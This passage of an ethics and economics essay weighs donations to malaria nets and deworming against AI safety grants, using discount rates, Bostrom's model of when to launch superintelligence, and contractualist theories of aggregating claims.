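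The rate applies to income, and according to the note, GiveWell doesn't discount deaths averted. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (Kudymowa and Hu), which GiveWell commissioned from Rethink Priorities in 2023, reports instead that GiveWell discounts health benefits by the 1.4 points alone. The difference is large for nets, because at 1.4 per cent a year, 60 years of life count as about 41. If GiveWell applies no discount, its estimates for nets include no allowance for a catastrophe, and a donor who puts *c* at 10 per cent and *D* at ten years would need to reduce them by about 8 per cent.

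Kudymowa and Hu suggested raising the overall rate to 4.3 per cent, mainly because of faster expected growth. They kept the 1.4 points for the risk of catastrophe because the figure seemed roughly in line with other estimates and they found no strong reason to change it, but they had spent little time on it and had low confidence in it. The other estimates differed widely. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, generally used 0.225 per cent a year for periods longer than 25 years. The charity evaluator SoGive, whose review Joshi wrote, suggested 2.3 per cent after adding up separate risks from nuclear weapons, geopolitical instability, pandemics, AI and other causes. A saved child's 60 years would count as about 56 at the lower rate and 33 at the higher.

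One critic argued in 2022 that GiveWell's 1.4 points were too low to include AI. The critic used two estimates of when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would have an even chance of arriving. These were 2040 and, from a survey of AI researchers, 2059, which gave constant yearly chances of 3.8 and 1.9 per cent. Raising GiveWell's total rate to 7 per cent would cut the estimated value of deworming by 45 to 46 per cent, and raising it to 5 per cent would cut it by 19 per cent. With Metaculus's 2032 date, the same method gives a yearly chance of about 11 per cent, and deworming would lose roughly four fifths of its estimated value.

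A reader replied that the arrival of powerful AI isn't the same as death. It could take years to make much difference in the poorest countries, and saving a life might be worth more if the person went on to live in a richer world. The reader thought life-saving aid should be discounted only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. This seems right, so a donor needs at least two discount rates. She should discount a net's benefits by the yearly risk of death, and deworming's by the yearly chance that AI either kills the recipients or makes them rich. In a similar exchange, *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people*, a contributor argued that the industrial revolution took a long time to help people far from the new technology. For aid focused on income, the date that matters is when AI reaches the poorest, which may be long after it exists.

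The critic also argued that GiveWell should use a range of possible discount rates instead of a single one. The value of a distant benefit rises more when the rate falls than it drops when the rate climbs by the same amount, so uncertainty about the rate raises the estimated value of deworming. If the right rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent, deworming is worth about 12 per cent more than at a flat 4 per cent. Rethink Priorities agreed with GiveWell to leave this point out of its review. The two criticisms change deworming's value in opposite directions, but an AI rate of 11 per cent a year would lower it by far more than using a range would raise it.

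GiveWell has told a reader that even a 10 per cent discount rate would probably not change its list of top charities. All four would look less cost-effective, though some of their funding gaps would be affected more than others. Deworming would also look less cost-effective, because its benefits arrive only when the children are adults. On the timetable in GiveWell's model, it would lose about two thirds of its value at 10 per cent. The effect on the top charities is much smaller. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) puts long-term income at 20 to 30 per cent of their benefits. If that income followed deworming's timetable, a 7 per cent rate would remove only about 9 to 14 per cent of their total value.

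GiveWell still seems to use the 4 per cent rate. In January 2026 the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of Kudymowa and Hu's report. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) concludes that GiveWell should move from 4 to 4.3 per cent, though with enormous uncertainty about the inputs. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) calls both rates reasonable and the difference unimportant, since the right rates probably vary more than that between regions. However, the report dates from 2023, and the evaluators may have assumed that its figure for GiveWell's rate was still current.

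Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that GiveWell applies its 4 per cent discount rate to proportional gains in income. For someone whose income grows by 3 per cent a year, a 10 per cent raise is worth more dollars every year, so the equivalent rate for dollars is more than 7 per cent. GiveWell's rate therefore looks lower than those of organisations that discount dollars, but it is often higher when converted to dollar terms.

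Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, faced the same question about extinction. It uses a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the British government's rate for public projects, and 5 per cent for cautious estimates. A member of its research team worked out that a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over a century, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, is only about 0.2 per cent a year. The person who had asked felt that this didn't capture how much such a risk should matter. The small figure is correct for a discount rate, which measures how much a catastrophe would take away from aid already given. It doesn't measure how bad the catastrophe would be or how much good preventing it would do, so a donor has to compare those separately.

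### Whether aid can wait

Some donors would accept all these figures and still put safety first, because they could fund aid later. People will still be dying of malaria in ten years, but the chance to make AI safe may last only until someone builds it. The Rethink Priorities essay discusses a version of this argument in which donors hold on to their resources until AI's effects are clear and then go back to other causes.

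Timing does matter to a donor who adds up deaths. Suppose she can make both grants, ten years apart, and the danger from AI will have passed by the second date. If she funds safety work first, she averts 8,000 expected deaths from the catastrophe and, if the world survives, which is 90 per cent likely, another 200 from malaria. If she buys nets first, she averts 200 deaths, and the safety grant comes too late. But on the example's figures she would have chosen safety work even without the argument about waiting.

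A donor who must justify her choice to each person can make little use of the argument, because different children will need nets in ten years. A two-year-old who dies of malaria next year gains nothing from a net that reaches her village in 2036. At the current rate, malaria would kill more than four million African children under five during a ten-year wait, though the donor's million could save only about 200 of them.

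Waiting might save more lives in total. At Cook's 5 per cent growth, $1 million becomes about $1.6 million in ten years. If nets still cost the same per life saved, that would avert some 325 deaths, or about 290 after allowing for a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 200 if the money is spent now. But the cost per life saved may rise. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster mainly because it expects much more money for global health in future, which will use up the cheapest opportunities. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand, and the Rethink Priorities essay adds that a field that pauses its work loses expertise.

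People who expect advanced AI soonest have the least reason to postpone aid, because postponed aid does good only if no catastrophe has happened by then and the poor still need it. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, reasoned that if superintelligence goes horribly he will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully nobody will need his help that badly. Both possibilities pushed him to give to global health soon. Coefficient Giving calls the rapid progress of AI a secondary reason for increasing its aid funding, because it expects AI to reduce the need for aid if people handle it safely. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, concludes that AI wealth and short timelines now determine bednet budgets.

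ScienceMon's reasoning leaves out the outcomes in between. One person replied that AI could make human labour nearly worthless and leave billions without work or savings, in which case money saved now would be worth more later and the need for it would be greater. Cook, in the same discussion, guessed that money would probably not be useful after AGI and that people should give more aggressively now. If the first person is right, a donor should save some money for later, but that argument doesn't support funding AI safety.

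The claim that safety work is urgent also has to account for how long research takes. The assumed ε is one in a million whether the catastrophe is two years away or thirty, but the effect probably depends on the date, because researchers must be hired and trained, their ideas have to work, and companies have to adopt them. If the grant's effect builds up evenly over ten years, it would have a fifth of its full effect against a catastrophe two years away, and half against one five years away.

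This removes the advantage that early dates gave to the safety grant. With a catastrophe two years away, the grant would be worth about 6 minutes of expected life to each person, instead of 31. With five years it would be worth 14, with ten years 26 and with twenty years 21. Shorter timelines put more years of each person's life at stake, but they leave less time for the money to save them. At a *c* of 10 per cent, the average pool member's chance of a net is worth between 28 and 30 minutes at all these dates, so she would prefer that chance whichever forecast is right. The two-year figure for nets is too high, because many would arrive too late.

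*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a funder of safety work should weigh both how likely each timeline is and how much her money could achieve if it turned out to be true. Changing the internal policies of AI companies can help within a year or two, whereas training new researchers helps only if powerful AI is still many years away. A donor who believes that catastrophe is close has the same problem whether she gives to a training programme or to deworming, because the benefit may arrive too late.

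## What a good AI outcome, or a slower one, does for aid recipients

The comparison so far covers only the deaths that AI might cause. Many people who fear a catastrophe also think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure most diseases, reverse ageing and make people rich if it goes well. A girl saved from malaria by a bed net this year might then live for centuries. This possibility means she would lose more by dying, whether from malaria or in a catastrophe. It also gives people near death a reason to want superintelligence soon.

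### Saving a child or sending cash

A model posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, compares spending $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria with spending it to give a year's salary to each of five two-adult families in Kenya. The author measures how well a life goes by the natural logarithm of its total welfare, so doubling a person's lifetime welfare counts the same whether it was low or high to begin with.

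In the model, an ordinary life lasts 80 years and contains one unit of welfare a year. If superintelligence arrives, it arrives in 50 years, and anyone alive then lives to 1,000 and enjoys 1,000 units a year. The author says all these numbers are invented.

Without superintelligence, saving the child raises her lifetime welfare from 5 to 80, which is worth ln 80 − ln 5, or 2.77. Cash doubles each adult's lifetime welfare, which is worth 0.69 each and 6.93 for all ten, so cash does more good. If superintelligence is certain, the child's lifetime welfare if saved is 950,050, and saving her is worth 12.15. Cash then adds only 50 units to each adult's 950,050, which is worth about 0.0005 for all ten. With an even chance of superintelligence, saving the child is worth 7.46 and cash 3.47. On these figures, saving the child does more good than cash if the chance of superintelligence is above about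 25 per cent.

The model greatly overvalues cash, because it assumes that one year's salary doubles a person's welfare for life, including the years already lived. If cash doubled welfare for only two years, the ten adults would gain 0.25 between them, and saving the child would be worth eleven times as much even with no prospect of superintelligence. But when superintelligence is likely, the logarithm undervalues cash. It implies that a hungry year matters less to a mother because she will later live for centuries, which is hard to believe.

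The model assumes that superintelligence is always good. One reader, who thought it would probably kill everyone, pointed out that it could shorten the median life while lengthening the average one. The author replied that the argument would still have force at an 80 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of very long, good lives and a 10 per cent chance of no change. It would, but not enough to reverse the ranking. If extinction also came in 50 years, the model's figures would be 6.2 for cash and 3.4 for the child, reducing the advantage of cash from 2.5:1 to 1.8:1.

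Other readers doubted that saving existing lives would matter so much after superintelligence, which could create any number of happy people. The author answered that children are alive now, and that being able to replace them doesn't make their deaths acceptable. Another reader, who had no settled view, suggested that a saved child might only take a share of a fixed stock of resources from everyone else, and worried more generally that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of most aid. The author replied that the suggestion holds only if nothing matters except total welfare. On that view, killing infants and replacing them with equally happy people would be no loss, which is contrary to common-sense morality.

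### Centuries at stake in both grants

The same reasoning applies to the choice between nets and safety work. Suppose that the critical date is ten years away, *c* is 10 per cent, and anyone alive at that date will live another 1,000 years, instead of another 50, if there is no catastrophe. The net is then worth 166 days of expected life to a covered person, up from ten days, and the safety grant is worth nearly nine hours, up from 26 minutes. The net is still worth about 455 times as much as the grant, down from 550 times.

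The pool member's position changes much more. The average member preferred the safety grant only if *c* was above 20 per cent when 50 years were at stake after the date, but with 1,000 years at stake she prefers it once *c* passes 1 per cent. This is because the ten years a net would give her before a catastrophe are now a tiny part of what she could gain. At a *c* of 10 per cent, the safety grant is worth about 10 per cent more to her than her chance of a net. The hope of a very long life therefore restores the case for safety work that the dates had weakened, but only for people who don't know whether they will get a net.

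Small children in the pool are still better off with the chance of a net unless *c* is above about 81 per cent. Among older people, the chance of a long life matters most to those with little ordinary life left. A man who expects to die in twelve years previously gained more from his chance of a net, but now gains far more from the safety grant. But a man who expects to die in nine years would gain nothing from the safety grant.

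These results assume that the nine-hundredth year of life is worth as much as the ninth. Under the logarithmic measure, an average pool member aged five would prefer the safety grant only if *c* were above about 10 per cent. Living to 15 instead of dying at five triples her lifetime welfare, which is a large gain on this measure even compared with living 1,000 years.

A good AI outcome reduces the value of aid that raises later earnings, such as deworming, because someone who is already rich by then will hardly notice the extra income.

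### Safety work that delays AI

The safety grant considered so far makes AI safer without changing when it arrives, as a grant for testing AI systems or studying how to control them might. Other safety work tries to slow AI down, for example by campaigning for a pause, to give researchers more time. A delay would harm the poor only if AI could also save lives, in which case everyone who dies during the delay would lose the chance of being saved.

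In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the people alive. If a good AI outcome would have given them all very long lives, a year's delay is worthwhile for the average person only if the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to make up for the extra chance of dying before it arrives. The table shows how many percentage points the risk would have to fall when *c* is 10 per cent.

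| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Fall in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 0.75% | 0.7 points |
| Average in Mozambique | 1.1% | 1.0 points |
| Child under five in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1.7% | 1.5 points |
| Baby in its first year in Mozambique | 6.2% | 5.6 points |

Suppose each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point. A grant that worked only through delay would then have to postpone superintelligence by about 53 minutes to lower everyone's risk by one in a million. During those 53 minutes, someone with Mozambique's average death rate would have about a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The average pool member would therefore gain nothing from such a grant and would prefer her chance of a net. A small child would be worse off than if the donor had kept the money, whereas the original safety grant would not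 have left her worse off.

A person covered by a bed net already stood to gain much more from the net than from AI safety work, and a delay in AI widens that gap. The net also makes the delay less harmful to her, because she is less likely to die while she waits. Bostrom makes the general point that a longer wait is justified when fewer people die of ordinary causes, so a donor who supports slowing AI down has an extra reason to care about nets.

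### Bostrom's case for moving soon

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, had noted that this view favours speed. In his new paper, he tries to work out how much speed it favours. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

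In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long they would live if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

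In the more detailed models, people can wait while safety work lowers the risk. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row after the first adds one feature to the model in the row above.

| Model | If the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3 per cent | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
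| Life twice as good after superintelligence | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less to the long-lived | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom also argues that timing matters most near the end of development, because researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

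Bostrom's basic model recommends launching superintelligence too early because it turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. That is more than three times the rate implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive are young, and their deaths are decades away. In his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *r*), where *a* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *b* is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With his figures that is 19 per cent, so a risk that starts at 20 per cent justifies waiting only eight months. With the world's actual death rate it is 6 per cent, and the wait is eleven years. The best wait is somewhat shorter than that, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, and it would be shorter still if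 superintelligence also made life better.

The poor still have reason to want an earlier launch than other people do. With Mozambique's death rate, the same formula gives a wait of about seven and a half years. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance. He also argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

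These differences matter more on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks such a view favours an earlier launch, partly because the sick and the old cannot wait for better odds. He rejects one argument for a later launch, that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. He thinks those years seem to add little today because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

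But giving priority to the worst off supports funding bed nets at least as strongly as it supports speeding up AI. A child who will die of malaria next year is about as badly off as anyone can be, and getting superintelligence in eight years instead of ten would not save her.

In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view. Several commenters objected that existing people care about their children's future and humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that concern for grandchildren is a reason to wait, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry.

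Another commenter tested how much the results depend on counting only existing people by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and the same rate of safety progress as in the table, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and those who waited could still expect to live 1,008 years. This weakens the case for haste, though the wait would harm the poor more than the rich, since more of them would die during it.

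### Whether delay harms the people who die waiting

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes the usual argument for delaying AI, which is that a catastrophe would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Its author argues that AI systems that replaced humans might build a civilisation of their own, so a takeover wouldn't necessarily destroy the value of the far future as an asteroid impact would. A takeover would then mainly harm people alive at the time, and delay harms them too, because they may die before AI finds cures for their diseases. The author thinks speeding AI up makes more sense for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent. Critics replied that nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. That dispute makes little difference to a donor justifying the choice to a living aid recipient.

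A commenter on Bostrom's paper said that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people. Another objected that delayed medical progress is only a forgone benefit, arguing that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not harmed the patients who go on to die, whereas a factory that gave them cancer has. The first commenter replied that governments that banned AI research would be more like a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating than like the retired scientist.

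The distinction between harming and failing to help matters less when a donor compares two gifts. If withholding a cure by slowing AI is only a failure to help, so is leaving a village without bed nets. On Curran's definition, a person's claim depends on how much difference the choice makes to her, so someone who would die during a delay has a claim against it whether the delay harms her or only fails to help her. She would have a stronger complaint if the donor's campaign blocked a treatment that would otherwise have reached her.

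In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people's stated preferences may differ from what would be best for them. So his models imply that the poor should want superintelligence sooner, but they don't show that the poor do want it. Likewise, a donor who funds faster or slower AI to serve the interests of the poor hasn't thereby shown that the poor want it.

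### Who would share the benefits

All these calculations assume that a girl in Mozambique could have a very long life, as a billionaire could. A LessWrong user called smith sfu ca questioned this, saying that elites might capture the benefits, whole countries might be excluded, and new treatments might spread slowly. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and no one else lived longer than they do now, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

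A reader of *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the companies that owned advanced AI would care for the poor and sick when existing cures fail to reach them. Bed nets support this point, since they are cheap and more than half the people at risk of malaria in sub-Saharan Africa still don't get them. Coey (2026) suggests that AI may make radical life extension possible but expensive, in which case the poor would probably wait longest for it.

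The opposite view is that superintelligence would make everything so cheap that even mostly selfish owners would share it. Some commenters on Bostrom's paper thought this plausible, while others feared that people with absolute power would treat the powerless cruelly. A future with such cruelty could be worse for the poor than an early death, and safety work that only kept AI from taking over would not prevent it.

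A donor can express these doubts as a probability that a particular person gets the long life. The table assumes that the critical date is ten years away, that *c* is 10 per cent except where it is the unknown, and that the person would otherwise live 50 more years after that date. A long life adds another 950 years.

| Chance that a long life reaches her | Net, to a covered person, compared with the safety grant | Average pool member prefers safety if *c* exceeds | Small child in the pool prefers safety if *c* exceeds |
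|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 times | 20% | Never |
| 10% | 485 times | 7% | 87% |
| 50% | 460 times | 2% | 82% |
| 100% | 455 times | 1% | 81% |

Doubts about whether the gains from AI will be shared therefore give the average person in the pool more reason to prefer her chance of a net to AI safety work. Someone who would be covered by a net prefers it in every row of the table.

If safety work delays AI, doubts about whether a recipient would share in AI's benefits strengthen the case for that work. If none of the benefits would reach her, a year's delay does her no harm, and at a *c* of 10 per cent it gives her about five extra weeks of expected life by postponing a possible catastrophe. But the possible gain from AI is so large that, on the table's figures and Mozambique's death rate, a delay that made AI no safer would be bad for her once her chance of a long life passed about 1 per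 cent.

People would also die if treatments spread slowly, just as they would if superintelligence launched late. If new medicines reached Mozambique twenty years after they reached London, about as many Mozambicans would die waiting as in a twenty-year pause. Getting the medicines there a year sooner would therefore help Mozambicans as much as launching superintelligence a year earlier, without raising anyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe.

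## Comparing the strongest individual claims on each side

On the ex ante view, a person who gains from both grants has a single claim, because the strength of a claim is the difference between her prospects under the two options. A covered person's gain from the safety grant is therefore subtracted from her claim to the net. In the example, with *c* at 10 per cent, a net raises the average covered person's chance of surviving both threats by 450 in a million and the safety grant would raise it by one in a million, so her claim to the aid grant is 449 in a million.

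The overlap weakens her claim in two ways. The net is worth less to her because she might still die from AI, which reduces its value by a tenth, from 500 in a million to 450. Subtracting her own gain from safety work reduces it by only 1 in a million more.

Pairwise comparison is between the strongest individual claims on each side. Among the people covered, small children have the strongest claim, because most people who die of malaria are small children. The table uses the same age assumptions as before and gives each gain as added chances per million of surviving both threats.

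| Person | Gain from the aid grant | Gain from the safety grant | Claim after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered child under five | 2,250 | 1 | 2,249 for aid |
| Covered older person | 132 | 1 | 131 for aid |
| Anyone the nets would miss | 0 | 1 | 1 for safety |
| Child under five in the pool, before the charity chooses places | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 for aid |
| Older person in the pool, before the charity chooses places | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 for safety |

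Once the charity has a list of whom it will cover, a covered child's claim to the aid grant is more than 2,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to the safety grant. Before there is a list, the strongest claim is still to the aid grant, though by a much smaller margin. The average pool member does slightly better with the safety grant, but a small child in the pool has a claim of 3.5 in a million to the aid grant, while nobody's claim to the safety grant is more than one in a million.

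### How effective safety work would have to be

In their post for Rethink Priorities, Fischer and his co-author concede that safety work would win if the risk from AI were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough, but they add three caveats. The catastrophe would have to come soon enough to threaten people now alive. People commonly assume that work against extinction might lower the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, so each person's benefit is heavily discounted. Estimates of the risk from AI in the next few decades also differ enormously, and many are quite low.

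A high probability would not by itself reverse the verdict. If *c* were 50 per cent instead of 10 and the safety grant still lowered it by one in a million, the covered child's claim would fall from 2,249 to 1,249 in a million. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) considers a similar objection, that her argument works only against risks that are small to begin with. She replies that claims to long-term work are weak mainly because nobody can reduce the risks by much, whatever their size. She allows that a large risk might strengthen the claims of the people who face it, if worse-off people deserve extra weight. But a high risk from AI also threatens the covered child, so this extra weight would apply to both sides.

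The verdict could reverse if safety work were far more effective. Each increase in ε strengthens the claims of people the nets would miss and weakens the covered child's claim to her net by the same amount. The two claims are equal when ε is 1,125 in a million. If covered children gained nothing from safety work, ε would have to be 2,250 in a million, so the overlap halves the effectiveness needed to reverse the verdict. Between those two figures, the child would still be better off with the net, but someone the nets would miss would have more to lose if the donor chose nets than the child would if the donor chose safety work.

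Even half would be very hard to achieve. If every $1 million lowered the risk by 1,125 in a million, then $89 million would eliminate a 10 per cent risk. That is about a third of what GiveWell approved for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Before the charity has chosen where to distribute nets, the strongest claims on each side are equal when ε is 2.25 in a million. That is little more than twice the assumed figure, and nobody knows the effect of safety spending to within a factor of two. The concession by Fischer and his co-author covers a good many donors with fairly ordinary views about AI if a gift for nets is the random draw they describe, but almost none if the donor is funding a campaign whose districts are already settled.

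Some outcomes of AI might also be worse than death, which would strengthen the claims to safety work. Fischer and his co-author suppose that a donor can lower one person's chance of being tortured for 50 years and then killed from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, or lower another's chance of dying now from 20 to 10 per cent. They find it plausible that the first person has the stronger claim. If claims are proportional to expected loss, being tortured and killed in this way must be more than 1,000 times as bad as death. A safety grant that lowered everyone's risk of it by one in a million would then come close to matching the covered child's claim.

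They doubt the argument works, because such a future would need a very specific kind of misaligned AI that was also powerful enough to carry out the torture. They also think contractualists may ignore extremely small chances, since the point of discounting harms by their probability is to find out what people could reasonably accept. They call it "quite strained" to tell a child that she must risk malaria to make torture by AI slightly less likely.

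### Whether the small claims are relevant

Under partial aggregation, the donor may add up the claims of the nearly eight billion people the nets would not cover only if each claim is strong enough to be relevant to the covered child's. If they are, the safety grant is clearly better, since it would avert 8,000 deaths in expectation and the nets would avert 180.

Curran's Sacrifice Test gives a fairly clear result for someone like Arthur's dying patients, but less so for a child covered by a net. The choking child in Harry's case will probably die unless Harry crosses the road, whereas a net lowers a covered child's risk by only about 1 in 445. The test is whether a person could permissibly refuse to run a one-in-a-million risk of death to spare a stranger's child a 1-in-445 risk. American drivers and passengers run roughly a one-in-a-million risk in ten car trips, according to a figure cited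 in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024). Refusing to make ten ordinary car trips for the child's sake would be hard to defend if the trips had no other downside. The small claims are then irrelevant and aid wins, though this verdict is less secure than the one about Harry.

The result is different before the charity has a list. A person may surely decline a one-in-a-million risk when accepting it would spare a stranger a risk only three and a half times as large, so the small claims now pass the test. Adding up the claims on each side favours the safety grant by about 7,900 to 105. Pairwise comparison favours aid at both stages, but a partial aggregationist would switch from the safety grant to aid once she saw the list.

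Voorhoeve's account of relevance explains why the covered child's position matters so much. In Curran's summary, people may give their own lives some extra weight, even when their claim deprives somebody else of help, but they may not press a claim when their own loss would be much smaller than the other person's. For example, a mother in the next village, which is getting no nets, might be as poor as the covered family and stand to gain a one-in-a-million reduction in risk from the safety grant. On Voorhoeve's account, she still may not press that claim against a child who would lose more than 2,000 times as much.

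### Positions that one person could fill

On the ex post view, claims belong to positions, such as "the child who would die of malaria without a net" or "a person who would die in the catastrophe", rather than to named people. A girl called Amina could fill either position, depending on how things turn out, so the fact that the same named people could benefit from both aid and AI safety work doesn't mean that the positions overlap.

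When people run separate risks, as with malaria, Curran lists the possible deaths in order and weights each by the chance that there will be at least that many. In the example, the nets would almost certainly save at least 170 people, so the first 170 claims count at close to full strength. The 200th counts at about half strength and the 230th at about 2 per cent. She would discount each of the eight billion claims on the other side by 99.9999 per cent.

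In the ex post comparison, the donor subtracts nothing from the malaria claims, because whoever fills the first position would die before the safety work could help her. The overlap affects this comparison only through survival dependence, which reduces her loss. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe ten years from now, she could expect 55 more years instead of 60.

Kacper Kowalczyk objected to Curran that changing the order of the steps would reverse her result. A death in a catastrophe is as bad for the person who dies as a death from malaria. If the donor decides which claims are relevant before discounting them, all eight billion are relevant, and the donor can then add them up and discount the total. Curran replies that the same order would let one islander's tiny risk from a falling plane exclude every traveller's convenience from consideration, which discounting was meant to prevent.

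Curran justifies programmes of disaster prevention as a whole, but a donor would struggle to justify the whole field of AI safety in the same way, because natural disasters recur and a catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once. If *c* is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody would have died even without the field, so a donor can't reasonably expect it to save anyone. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, and that the field could prevent it, could still justify the field this way, but few of the survey estimates are that high.

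### Lohmar's objection

In a comment on the Rethink Priorities post, Jakob Lohmar, who was writing a paper on limited aggregation, raised the objection illustrated by the two-missile case. He called the ex ante view clearly false because it favours one identified person over any number of people who can't be identified in advance, even if the identified person stands to lose only a finger. He said he knew of nobody who accepted this, and that defenders of the view usually call it one of several kinds of moral reason instead.

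The objection threatens the case for nets even before safety work is considered. Suppose the donor could instead spend her $1 million on an operation for one patient who would otherwise certainly die. The patient's claim would be about 400 times as strong as a covered child's, so the donor would have to save her and let some 200 people die of malaria. Another commenter on the Rethink Priorities post imagined a woman called Mary, whose cure costs $1 billion, or about $3 from every American, which is close to the price of a net. Lohmar thought the ex ante view might even favour giving to needy people the donor knows, who could benefit a hundred times less than the global poor but would be much more certain to benefit.

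Fischer replied that claims also depend on cost, and that people have weaker claims to large sums than to small ones. He also suggested comparing only the options that a philanthropist already takes seriously. That would keep Mary's claim from counting against nets, but only because the donor wasn't considering her.

The overlap argument depends on the same view, because a donor who tells a recipient that her own risk falls too is appealing to her prospects. If prospects are a poor guide to whom a donor should help, that appeal is much weaker. Anyone who accepts Lohmar's objection has a simpler reason to fund safety work, which Lohmar hinted at when he mentioned Francis's then-unpublished paper.

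Francis begins with a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. A rescuer can save those 800, whoever they are, or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Francis thinks the rescuer should obviously save the 800, which means a New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk must be relevant to Ted's certain death. He argues that the relevance of one person's claim can't depend on how many other people have similar claims, or on whether one action would satisfy them all. Otherwise the rescuer would not be considering people one at a time, and doing so was the reason for restricting aggregation. So a New Yorker's claim remains relevant if all eight million share a single one-in-10,000 risk, so that either all of them die or none do. Francis concludes that removing that risk can matter more than saving 100 Texans from certain death.

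By the same reasoning, the donor should fund safety work, since the eight billion small claims now count and outweigh the claims to nets by 8,000 to 180. The overlap barely affects this result, because the ratio would still be about 7,200 to 180 if the safety grant did nothing for the 811 million people in extreme poverty.

Francis also has an answer to the problem of the islander. He argues that whether a claim remains relevant depends on the severity of the possible harm, while whether it makes other claims irrelevant depends on that severity multiplied by the harm's probability. The islander's claim against death therefore always counts, but the death is too improbable for that claim to exclude the travellers' claims.

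Francis accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this. If one Californian chosen at random will die, and everyone in Texas will get a migraine, the rescuer should prevent the migraines, provided there are enough of them to be worse in total. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks a theory with this result has failed. Francis replies that making in-flight entertainment systems almost certainly kills somebody through air pollution (perhaps 100 to 330 people a year, on his very rough figures), and that it is far from obvious that airlines should give the systems up.

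The consequence matters for nets because nobody can identify the children they would save. A covered child's claim is worth about 50 days of expected life if the catastrophe is ten years away. On Francis's view, that might be enough to rule out counting headaches against it, but perhaps not broken fingers. Enough broken fingers could then outweigh 200 deaths from malaria. A donor who adopts his view to defend safety work also weakens the covered child's protection against large numbers of smaller harms.

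### Justifying the choice to a poor mother

Suppose the desperately poor person in Fischer and his co-author's post lives in a village on the charity's list, her child is two, and the donor has chosen safety work.

The donor can truthfully say that the child's own risk of dying in a catastrophe has fallen. But that is worth about 26 minutes of expected life, and the net was worth about 50 days. The mother could add that the donor's own risk has fallen by just as much, which makes the gift odd compensation.

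The donor could also say that other people are as poor as this mother and would never have received a net. The aid grant would provide nets to at most 400,000 of the 811 million people in extreme poverty. The others gain from the safety grant and get nothing from the aid grant, so by choosing safety the donor has not simply put rich people, or people not yet born, ahead of the poor.

The donor's point answers one complaint against the safety grant. Many people who hold the ex ante view give extra weight to the claims of the worse off, and most of the grant's beneficiaries live above the poverty line. Between two equally poor people the extra weight cancels out, but the covered child stands to gain more than 2,000 times as much. Pairwise comparison therefore still favours the covered child, even though the donor has shown that the conflict is partly among the poor.

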